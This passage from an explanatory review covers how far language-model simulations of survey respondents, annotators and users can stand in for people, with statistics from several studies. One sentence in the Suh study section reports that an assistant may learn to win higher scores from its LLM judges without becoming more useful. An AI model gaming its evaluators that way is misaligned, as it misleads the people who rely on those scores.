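### Correcting an average with a few human answers

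Researchers who only need a population average can leave the simulator as it is and correct its result. This is rectification. They simulate N people, collect real answers from a separate random sample of n people and simulate those n people as well. The corrected average is

θ̂ = (1/N) Σ λŷᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − λŷⱼ)

The first sum runs over the N simulated people and the second over the n real ones. Here yⱼ is a real person's answer, ŷ is a simulated answer, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much the simulator counts. (It has nothing to do with the lapse rate.)

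Suppose 70% of 10,000 simulated people choose A. Among 100 real people, 55 choose A, while the simulator predicts that 68 of the same 100 will. With λ = 1, the estimate is 70 + 55 − 68 = 57%. With λ = 0, it is 55%, the plain human average. Any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, because the simulator's systematic error appears in both simulated percentages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

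What the simulator can add is precision, and for that it has to predict which people answer differently from the average. If N is very large and λ has its best value, the variance of the estimate is

Var(θ̂) = Var(y)(1 − ρ²) / n

where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and their simulated ones. The share of human answers saved is therefore ρ². A correlation of 0.7 would save about half of them. The average correlation of 0.20 that *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports would save only 4%.

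*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, fine-tuning and rectification on three questions. One, from an American nutrition survey, concerned how many calories people had eaten in a day. The other two, from Pew's American Trends Panel, asked people to compare their standard of living with their parents' and to rate how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Four language models simulated the participants, and 100 human answers were available for the correction. The table gives the error in the estimated average as a percentage of the true value, averaged over the three questions. The last column shows how much the simulated answers added to the precision of the 100 human ones.

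| Simulated people | No correction | Corrected, λ = 1 | Corrected, best λ | Gain in human answers, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with demographics | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% | 3–6% |
| Prompted with a description based on past answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 1–14% |
| Fine-tuned on earlier waves of the same survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 1–3% |
| Fine-tuned on other survey data | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% | 1–2% |

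Without correction, all four methods did worse on average than a crude baseline that used no language model. The baseline used people's calories from the previous day and random answers to the two opinion questions, and its average error was 24.1%.

Rectification greatly reduced the errors, but almost all of the reduction came from the human answers. At best, 100 human answers and a simulator were as precise as 114 human answers alone, and in most cases the simulator added less precision than seven extra people would have. The corrected estimates gave the simulator little weight, with the best λ at about 0.15 for the nutrition question and 0.3 and 0.05 for the other two. With λ fixed at 1, using the simulator reduced precision by as much as discarding 32 to 43 of the 100 human answers.

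A correction that works overall may not work for every subgroup. When Krsteski and colleagues used the corrected average to adjust a fine-tuned model's answers to the nutrition question, the error fell in six of seven subgroups but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% among women.

Rectification has a more basic limit for testing an elicitation method, because it produces a corrected number but no respondent the method can question. In the example with 70% and 57%, the correction shows that too many simulated people choose A, but not which of them should choose B. Switching some A answers to B at random would correct the total but, like shuffling, would weaken the link between people and their answers.

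The simulated answers themselves therefore have to improve. Krsteski and colleagues recommend using all the available human answers for fine-tuning when the goal is a model that can answer follow-up questions. That advice also applies to elicitation tests, except that testers must hold out some people's answers to check the result.

### Dividing a fixed budget

When researchers want to estimate an average, they have to decide how many human answers to use for fine-tuning and how many for the correction. With a simple split, they can't use the same answers for both, because the correction would come out too small.

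Krsteski and colleagues tried five ways of dividing 1,000 answers from the nutrition survey between fine-tuning and the correction. The error in the estimated average was lowest with 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction. Precision was highest with 800 for fine-tuning, but the results for that split were very uncertain. The researchers recommend reserving 60% to 80% for the correction.

Ye and colleagues derive the division from the learning curve. With λ = 1 and many simulated answers, the variance of the corrected average is approximately

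Var(θ̂) = (a s^(−α) + b) / (n − s)

where n is the total number of human answers, s is the number used for fine-tuning, and a, α and b describe the curve. Moving an answer to fine-tuning makes the numerator smaller but leaves fewer answers for the correction. For the wine ratings, the best share for fine-tuning is 10.3% when n is 10,000. In experiments that varied the share in steps of five percentage points, 10% gave the narrowest confidence intervals, and anything from 5% to 20% did almost as well. With 1,000 ratings, the same curve implies a share of about 14%. The share falls as the budget grows because fine-tuning gets closer to the floor set by b.

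Using a fine-tuned model beats simply averaging all the human answers only if the model explains a larger share of the variance in those answers than the share of them used to train it. A researcher who fine-tunes on 20% of the answers, for example, needs a model that explains more than 20% of the variance.

The next table gives the typical error in the average wine rating, in points, over 300 repetitions.

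| Human ratings | Plain average | Fine-tuned, no correction | Prompted and corrected | Fine-tuned and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.101 | 0.325 | 0.071 | 0.072 |
| 3,000 | 0.058 | 0.158 | 0.041 | 0.037 |
| 5,000 | 0.046 | 0.113 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 0.076 | 0.025 | 0.022 |

Fine-tuning a model on all the ratings without correcting its output was two to three times less accurate than averaging the ratings. Fine-tuning followed by correction needed 48% to 54% fewer ratings than averaging for the same precision. With 1,000 ratings, however, prompting a model and correcting its output did just as well without training.

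These savings are much larger than those in the study by Krsteski and colleagues, probably because the task was easier. The model predicted a critic's rating of a wine from the same critic's review, whereas a simulated survey respondent has to predict an opinion from background details and answers to other questions. The savings also don't count the 10,000 separate ratings that Ye and colleagues used to fit the learning curve. A researcher with only 1,000 ratings wouldn't have that extra data, although rougher curves from a few small training runs led to only modest losses.

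Part of the gain came from training the model to minimise the variance of its errors instead of their squared size, the standard goal. A model that always predicts five points too low is adequate here, since the correction removes a constant error. Ye and colleagues found that minimising the variance of the errors reduced the variance of the final estimate by 22% to 42% compared with standard training, but the difference was at most 2.4% when they first subtracted the average rating from the training data. The variance goal would be a poor choice for a synthetic respondent, because answers that are consistently five points too low are wrong.

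Better language models further reduce the need for training data. In another test, the researchers fitted only a linear adjustment to the ratings of four prompted models. Their rule assigned just 30 to 250 human ratings to fitting and the rest to the correction.

### How many people a language model is worth

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) expresses a simulator's accuracy as a number of people. The method uses past questions that have both human and simulated answers. For each question, it calculates a confidence interval from k simulated answers as if they had come from people, and widens it by a safety factor. As k increases, the intervals narrow until too many of them miss the human average. The largest k before that happens, adjusted for the safety factor, is the effective number of respondents.

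A simulator worth 58 people is about as informative as a random sample of 58. It is as if the simulator passed each question to one of 58 real people, chosen at random. Asking it 10,000 times would show precisely what those 58 people think, but very little more about the rest of the population than asking each of them once. On a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the margin of error with 58 people is 13 percentage points, though 10,000 simulated answers would appear to have a margin of only one point.

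The researchers tested eight language models, released between 2022 and 2025, on two sets of questions. They prompted the models with people's characteristics but didn't fit them to human answers.

| Questions | Human data | Effective number of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Social and political opinions | 385 questions, at least 400 answers each | About 58 for GPT-4o, the best model |
| School mathematics | 412 questions, at least 100 answers each | Around or below 20 for every model |

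For the opinion questions, a researcher who can ask 100 people would generally get better results by asking them than by using uncalibrated answers from GPT-4o. But the published values are set so that the intervals hold on about 95% of questions, which means they depend largely on the questions a model handles worst. GPT-4o may be worth more than 58 people on a typical question, and newer models may also do better.

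Measuring the number also takes human data. Even when each past question has many human answers, the guaranteed coverage can fall short of its target by up to √(2/m), where m is the number of past questions. With 100 questions, a 95% target guarantees only 81% coverage. In the experiments, which used about 230 past opinion questions, the actual coverage was close to or above the target. The guarantee also assumes that the new question is of the same kind as the past ones, so a researcher can't assume that the figure of 58 for GPT-4o also holds for questions about medical policy or consumer goods.

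Like rectification, the figure concerns only averages in a population, not how well the model imitates any one person.

### Why no sample size fits every question

The number of human answers needed differs even between questions in the same survey. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, define a question's rectification difficulty as the variance left in people's answers after making the best use of the simulated ones. If the difficulty is A, an estimate from n human answers has a variance of A/n, so a question with four times the difficulty needs four times as many people for the same precision.

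One study estimated the difficulty of 68 questions from Twin-2K-500, using GPT-4o's simulated answers, and of 133 questions from a large American election survey, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. For 26 of the Twin-2K-500 questions and 40 of the election questions, the best weight for the simulator was zero, so human answers alone were just as good. With the same number of people for every question, rectification lowered the average squared error by 3.6% in Twin-2K-500 and 1.5% in the election survey. The 3.6% reduction is close to the 4% that a correlation of 0.20 would give.

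Researchers can gain more by moving people from easy questions to difficult ones. If all questions matter equally and cost the same, the number of people assigned to each should be proportional to √A, the square root of its difficulty. For example, if 300 answers are divided between questions of difficulty 1 and 0.25, the harder question gets 200 and the easier one 100. Because the difficulty of a new question is unknown, Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a program to predict it from the wording, using questions that people had already answered. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.73 in Twin-2K-500 and 0.48 in the election survey.

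Together, rectification and this reallocation lowered the squared error by 11.4% and 10.5% compared with using only human answers, spread equally over the questions. A survey could therefore reach the same precision with about a tenth fewer human answers. Survey designers have long known that questions on which people differ more need larger samples, and assigning more people to those questions would probably achieve some of this improvement without a simulator.

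## Whether conclusions about elicitation methods carry over to people

Researchers who test elicitation methods on simulated people want to know which method would work best with real ones. The simulator doesn't have to be accurate for this, as long as it is about equally wrong for every method. If e_A and e_B are its errors in the scores of methods A and B, then

simulated lead of A = real lead of A + (e_A − e_B)

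Suppose elicitation method A scores 60 with people and method B scores 55. A simulator that adds 10 points to both overstates the scores but ranks the methods correctly. One that adds 2 points to A and 8 to B is closer on both scores, yet puts B ahead. To measure how much a simulator's error differs between methods, researchers have to run at least two methods on both simulated and real people, and few studies have done this.

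### The circular test

A simulated test is circular if the simulator generates answers with the same formula that the method uses to interpret them. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes such a test. Its method teaches a robot arm preferences that depend on context, such as keeping further away from a stove when it is hot. The method first learns how context changes the importance of each feature, then treats a person's reward as a weighted sum of the adjusted features. The simulated people also had rewards of this form, and they answered by the Bradley-Terry rule, which the method also assumes when it learns, according to the paper's appendix.

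The only difference was β, which was 20 in the simulator and 1 in the method. Because of the scale problem, this hardly affects what the method learns, but the high β made the simulated people very reliable. They picked the better option 88% of the time at a reward gap of 0.1 and 99% of the time at a gap of 0.25.

In this test, the new method needed a tenth as many preference questions as the other methods to reach the same accuracy. All the methods assumed the Bradley-Terry rule, so that assumption gave none of them an advantage. But the other methods had to infer the effects of context from general preferences, while the new method had the right structure built in. If real preferences don't have this structure, the new method's advantage could be smaller or disappear.

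Twelve people then taught the robot how far to stay from a stove and how far to keep a sharp utensil from a person. They rated the results higher when the method had learned from more of their answers. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues didn't try the rival methods with these participants, so the tenfold saving was shown only in simulation. The participants also differed more from one another than the simulated people did, since the simulated people all shared one hand-written rule for how sharpness should affect distance. Six of the 12 participants had roughly the same preference about the utensil, and the other six described five variations on it.

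A circular test can still catch programming errors, since a useful method should work when all its assumptions hold. The course-allocation test was less circular, because the students' reporting mistakes came from a laboratory experiment.

### Simulated choices with and without human variability

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) made a much fuller comparison in *AlpacaFarm*. They trained chatbots on simulated choices between replies, and separately on human choices, then checked whether the training methods ranked in the same order both times.

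All the methods started from LLaMA 7B, a small language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. This model wrote two replies to each of 10,000 further instructions, and an annotator picked the better one. The human annotators were 16 crowdworkers, chosen from 34 because they agreed with the researchers more than 70% of the time. The methods didn't choose their own questions, so the study tests how well they learn from answers but doesn't test the adaptive part of elicitation.

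Most of the methods begin by training a reward model on the choices. They differ in how they use its scores:

- Best-of-1024 writes 1,024 replies to an instruction and returns the one with the highest score.
- Expert iteration trains the chatbot to imitate such top-scoring replies.
- PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, gradually changes the chatbot so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

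Another method, Binary FeedME, has no reward model and simply trains the chatbot on the preferred replies.

The first simulator was GPT-4 with a single prompt. The second consisted of 13 simulated annotators that differed in language model, prompt wording and the examples in the prompt. For the training choices, the researchers also reversed 25% of the answers at random, equivalent to a lapse rate of 0.5. They measured variability by taking three answers from the same source and checking how often a fourth differed from the majority.

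| Source of the choices | Agreement with a majority of three people | Variability |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 0.35 |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 65% | 0.10 |
| 13 simulated annotators | 65% | 0.26 |
| The same with 25% of answers reversed | lower, because of the reversals | 0.43 |

GPT-4's agreement rate was similar to a crowdworker's, but its repeated answers to the same question varied far less than answers from different people did. If all the questions were equally hard, a variability of 0.35 would mean that people give the more popular answer about 73% of the time, while GPT-4 gives its own usual answer about 92% of the time.

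The second simulator overshot the human value. Under the same assumption, reversing about 12% of the answers instead of 25% would have matched it. The researchers had tuned the prompts by hand to resemble human annotators, so this simulator was calibrated in a loose sense, without a formal fit.

The difference in variability changed what the experiments showed. A reward model makes mistakes, and the harder a method searches for high scores, the more likely it is to find replies that score well by mistake. With human choices, the chatbots therefore got better at first and then worse as the methods pushed the score up. The noisy simulator reproduced this decline, but the single GPT-4 prompt did not, which would lead a researcher to continue the optimisation for too long. With the single prompt, best-of-1024 also came out far ahead of PPO. With human choices and human judges, PPO was ahead,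 beating a reference model in 55.1% of comparisons, while best-of-1024 beat it in 50.7%.

That human lead of 4.4 points is about 1.8 standard errors, so the true gap between the two methods may be smaller. But the human results don't support a large advantage for best-of-1024. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent choices make the reward model worse, so the decline starts sooner. When they removed parts of the simulator, the decline was strongest with both the 13 annotators and the random reversals, but it also seemed to occur with the reversals alone. A single noise setting may therefore be enough to reproduce much of the human pattern.

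The next table gives the main result, the percentage of comparisons that each model won against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. For the models the researchers trained, the simulation column uses simulated choices for both training and judging, and the human column uses human choices for both. For the other four models, only the judges differ between the columns.

| Model | Trained in the study | Simulation | People | Error |
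|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | no | 79.0 | 69.8 | +9.2 |
| ChatGPT | no | 61.4 | 52.9 | +8.5 |
| PPO | yes | 46.8 | 55.1 | −8.3 |
| Best-of-1024 | yes | 45.0 | 50.7 | −5.7 |
| Expert iteration | yes | 41.9 | 45.7 | −3.8 |
| Fine-tuned on 52,000 examples | yes | 39.2 | 40.7 | −1.5 |
| Fine-tuned on 10,000 examples (starting point) | yes | 36.7 | 44.3 | −7.6 |
| Binary FeedME | yes | 36.6 | 37.9 | −1.3 |
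| Davinci001 | no | 24.4 | 32.5 | −8.1 |
| LLaMA 7B without fine-tuning | no | 11.3 | 6.5 | +4.8 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.98. Including models such as GPT-4 and the raw LLaMA raises this figure, because they are so far apart that almost any judge would rank them correctly. Among the six models trained in the study, the correlation is 0.94, which corresponds to one pair of adjacent models being in swapped order.

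That swap is between the two models fine-tuned only on examples. People preferred the one with 10,000 examples, and simulated judges preferred the one with 52,000. In the table's other mismatch, people put PPO slightly ahead of ChatGPT, while simulated judges put ChatGPT ahead by 14.6 points. Both human margins are small enough to be due to chance. Dubois and colleagues consider neither mismatch serious, because they didn't expect more examples to hurt performance or a small model to beat ChatGPT. They had also told ChatGPT to keep its replies under 1,000 characters, and both human and simulated judges preferred longer replies.

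The errors in the last column are large, up to 9 points, but the ranking holds because the errors are similar for models that are close together. PPO's error is 2.6 points worse than that of best-of-1024, which is less than its 4.4-point lead with people. For PPO and ChatGPT, the errors have opposite signs and differ by 16.8 points, far more than the 2.2 points between them with people. The absolute win rate matters for judging whether a method is good enough, rather than which is best. PPO lost to the reference model more often than it won in simulation, but won more often than it lost with people.

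Simulation also predicted the size of the differences between methods less accurately than their order. Binary FeedME matched the starting point in simulation but lowered the win rate by 6.4 points with people. Expert iteration gained 5.2 points over the starting point in simulation but only 1.4 with people.

The human test left out two other methods because they had done badly in simulation during development. This saved money, but it meant the study could not show whether either method works better with people than it did in simulation.

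A simulator that ranks methods well may be a poor source of training data. When people judged the chatbots, the one trained with PPO on the noisy simulator's choices won 43% of comparisons, about the same as the 44% won by the model before PPO. Training on choices from a single GPT-4 prompt raised the win rate to 50%, and training on human choices raised it to 55%. The noise that makes the simulator useful for comparing methods degrades models trained on its choices, so a researcher may need separate simulators for the two purposes.

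### Error-free answers against a crowd of 50

The robot studies described earlier often use a synthetic teacher that never errs. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared this teacher with people on three tasks, in which a simulated two-legged body learns to stand, walk or run. The teacher always preferred the clip with the higher total reward under a hand-written reward function, and was not fitted to any human data. For the human version, 50 participants judged each pair of clips and the majority decided. Participants could also call the clips equal or say that they couldn't tell.

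The learning program received answers in ten rounds, one every 20,000 training steps, and used 100 pairs from each. The last round came at step 190,000, and training continued without further answers until step 500,000. The table gives the average score during each period. A score of 1 means the program did as well as one trained directly on the reward function.

| Task | Until the last round, people | Until the last round, synthetic | After it, people | After it, synthetic |
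|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The two sources of answers led to nearly the same scores for the first 190,000 steps, even though they often disagreed about which clip was better. The scores then diverged, most of all for standing. A researcher who stopped before then would have concluded that the synthetic teacher was an excellent substitute.

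Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the clips that people saw late in training. Once the robot nearly does what it should, two clips may differ only in details, and people's choices between them are less reliable than choices computed from the reward function. The reward models trained on human answers then didn't generalise well to behaviour close to the goal. The timing fits this explanation. Until the last round, new answers could correct the learned reward every 20,000 steps, but the robot then trained for another 310,000 steps without any correction.

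Random mistakes probably played little part, because taking the majority answer from 50 people removes most of them. If only 60% of people prefer the clip that the reward function favours, the majority will still pick it about 90% of the time. Participants also agreed with each other more as training went on, with Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is complete agreement) rising from about 0.1 to 0.45. That would be unlikely if they couldn't see any difference between the clips.

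The human respondents may have agreed on a standard that differed from the reward function's. In one example, a robot that was meant to walk learned to run when trained on human answers. The scoring favoured the synthetic teacher here, because the same reward function produced its answers and evaluated the results. The study reports no human judgements of the finished behaviour, so part of the gap between 0.61 and 0.96 may come from disagreement about what good standing looks like.

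At the very start, human answers led to higher scores than synthetic ones. After one round with identical clips, the scores with human and synthetic answers were 0.66 and 0.54 for standing, 0.87 and 0.69 for walking, and 1.01 and 0.96 for running. The clips at that stage showed mostly random movement, and people called many pairs equal, whereas the synthetic teacher always picked a winner. Metcalf and colleagues think these ties made the human answers more useful, as ties did in *B-Pref*.

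Metcalf and colleagues used only one learning algorithm, so their study measures the error in that algorithm's estimated performance but doesn't directly test whether the ranking of methods would change. But the error depended on the task and the stage of training. If one method learns mostly from early answers and another gains most from late ones, an error-free teacher would make the second look better than it is.

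### A method that chooses its own questions

Neither of these studies used human participants to compare ways of choosing questions. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) did. Its method, USERALIGN, searches a fixed pool of 20 or 40 replies or images for the one a person likes best. It keeps a set of preference weights that the person might have. At each step, it asks the person to compare the option that looks best so far with the one that could beat it by the widest margin.

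The method treats every answer as free of error and discards all weights that contradict it, which makes it fast but vulnerable to mistakes. A person who answers 5% of questions wrongly has only a 60% chance of answering ten questions without a mistake, and after a mistake the method discards that person's true weights. If no weights remain, the method falls back on the ones that fit all the answers best.

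Pădurean and colleagues tested USERALIGN on three kinds of simulated user. The first followed the Bradley-Terry rule, the second never made mistakes, and the third was GPT-4o-mini given a short description of a person. They fitted none of these to human answers. The test with Bradley-Terry users wasn't fully circular, because those users made mistakes that USERALIGN assumes users don't make. USERALIGN still reached good results with fewer questions than the other methods tested, including one that asks about random pairs and a more cautious version of USERALIGN that allows for mistakes.

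The researchers then recruited 960 people. Half role-played a person described to them, as GPT-4o-mini had done, and half answered for themselves. Each participant answered questions from one elicitation method, then compared the method's final choice with a standard reply or image. The table gives the percentage who preferred the method's choice after 10 questions about food or 20 about images.

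| | Random choice from the pool | Random questions | USERALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, role-played preferences | 44.2 | 78.3 | 89.2 |
| Food, own preferences | 43.8 | 76.7 | 85.8 |
| Images, role-played preferences | 46.9 | 81.5 | 90.0 |
| Images, own preferences | 42.3 | 79.2 | 82.4 |

The order was the same as in simulation, both here and after half as many questions. As with PRISM-X's aggregate ranking, simulated users gave the right order without any fitting. However, each difference between USERALIGN and random questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so the lead of 3.2 points on images could easily be chance. USERALIGN's lead was also smaller when people answered for themselves than when they played a role. If this is a real effect, simulating people from short descriptions exaggerates the benefit of well-chosen questions. The paper graphs the simulated results without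 listing the values, so it is difficult to say how far off the level was.

The human study left out the cautious version of USERALIGN. The two versions differ only in whether they allow for human mistakes, so those mistakes would matter most in a comparison between them. Judging whether it is wise to treat people's answers as error-free therefore still depends on the simulations.

### Simulated users in conversation

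An assistant often has to find out what somebody wants through conversation. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a small assistant by reinforcement learning, varying only the simulated user. The simulated user had a goal hidden from the assistant, and two language models scored each finished conversation.

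One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what people wrote in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The researchers then had 283 people write a blog post, a creative text or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each of at least five turns.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user (0–100) | Score with the fitted user (0–100) | Human choices won against the untrained assistant |
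|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fitted user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

In tests with the role-playing user, training with that user appeared to raise the score by 20 points, but people noticed no improvement (50.6%, 95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). The two trained assistants also scored almost the same in these tests, at 88.5 and 88.7, although people clearly preferred the one trained with the fitted user, choosing it in 57.3% of direct comparisons. The tests were therefore wrong about the assistants' ranking as well as the level of their scores.

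The fitted user put these two assistants in the right order, almost 10 points apart. But it also gave the assistant trained with the role-playing user a 12-point advantage over the untrained one, which people didn't confirm. This may be partly because the language models that scored the conversations had also supplied the rewards during training, so an assistant could learn to get higher scores from them without becoming more useful. The human study covered only writing, whereas the simulated conversations covered many subjects.

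Suh and colleagues tried to improve the role-playing user and tested the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of tasks from real conversations, with other language models as judges. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing user beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Starting each training conversation with a real person's opening message raised this to 59.9%, and adding descriptions of personality raised it to 61.3%. With the fitted user, a model trained on what people write, it was 68.4%. Newer and larger role-playing models brought no significant gain, but a larger fitted model raised the figure to 75.0%.

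Two studies replaced simulated customers with real people in τ-bench, a benchmark for AI agents that handle customer requests for airlines and shops. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared these people with 31 simulators. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. With most of the general-purpose language models as simulators, it succeeded more often than it did with people.

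These simulators were given instructions but not fitted to human customers, and they were easier to deal with than people were. Of people's messages, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. The simulators also gave details before the agent asked for them and seldom complained when the agent made a mistake. An agent that is bad at getting information from terse or annoyed customers would therefore seem better than it is.

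Four of the 31 simulators had been fine-tuned on other data to simulate users or behave like humans. The agent succeeded less often with these four than with human users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. One of the four models, UserLM-8B, sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent. It was trained on data from WildChat, as was the fitted user in the study by Suh and colleagues. Fitting a simulator to human conversations in one setting can therefore improve it for that setting but leave it unsuitable for another.

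Zhou and colleagues also tried to correct a simulator through its prompt. On 50 tasks, they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but it now expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. For tasks of similar difficulty, the average gap between simulated and human success rates grew from 0.18 to 0.29.

Only one agent dealt with real people, so this study shows that simulation misstates an agent's score but can't show whether it would also change the ranking of two agents. The study does raise doubt about the score that would be used to rank them. The benchmark decides whether a task succeeded by checking the final state of a database. In 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, the human customer considered the task successful, for instance because the agent had correctly explained that company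 policy didn't allow the request. Even a perfect simulator wouldn't fix this problem, because the score measures something other than what customers care about.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran the benchmark's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing the language model that simulated the customer changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. If two research groups test their agents with different simulators, a lead of less than 9 points may come from the simulators.

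The simulators made hard tasks look harder than they were with people and moderately difficult ones look easier. These errors affect two agents about equally and preserve their order if both struggle with the same tasks, but can change their order if they struggle with different ones. Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a ranking that holds for one group of users may not hold for another.

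### How large a human check has to be

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to see whether the ranking holds. The number of human judgements this takes depends mainly on how close the methods are. If people compare each method's results with a common reference and the win rates are near 50%, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about √(0.5/n), where n is the number of independent judgements per method. For a true difference g to equal two standard errors,

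n = 2/g²

Detecting a difference of 10 points takes about 200 judgements per method, compared with 800 for 5 points and 5,000 for 2 points. Dubois and colleagues used 805 instructions per model, so the 4.4-point difference between PPO and best-of-1024 remained uncertain. The USERALIGN study had 120 sessions per setting, and two standard errors came to about 10 points.

Asking people to choose directly between the results of two methods, as Suh and colleagues did, can take fewer judgements. A preference of 57.3% is two standard errors from an even split after about 190 independent choices. Several choices by the same person provide less information than the same number by different people, because one person's choices tend to go the same way.

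A human study that tests only the methods that did best in simulation can't detect a good method that the simulator underrated. Adding one or two methods that did badly would take little extra work and would show whether they also do badly with people.
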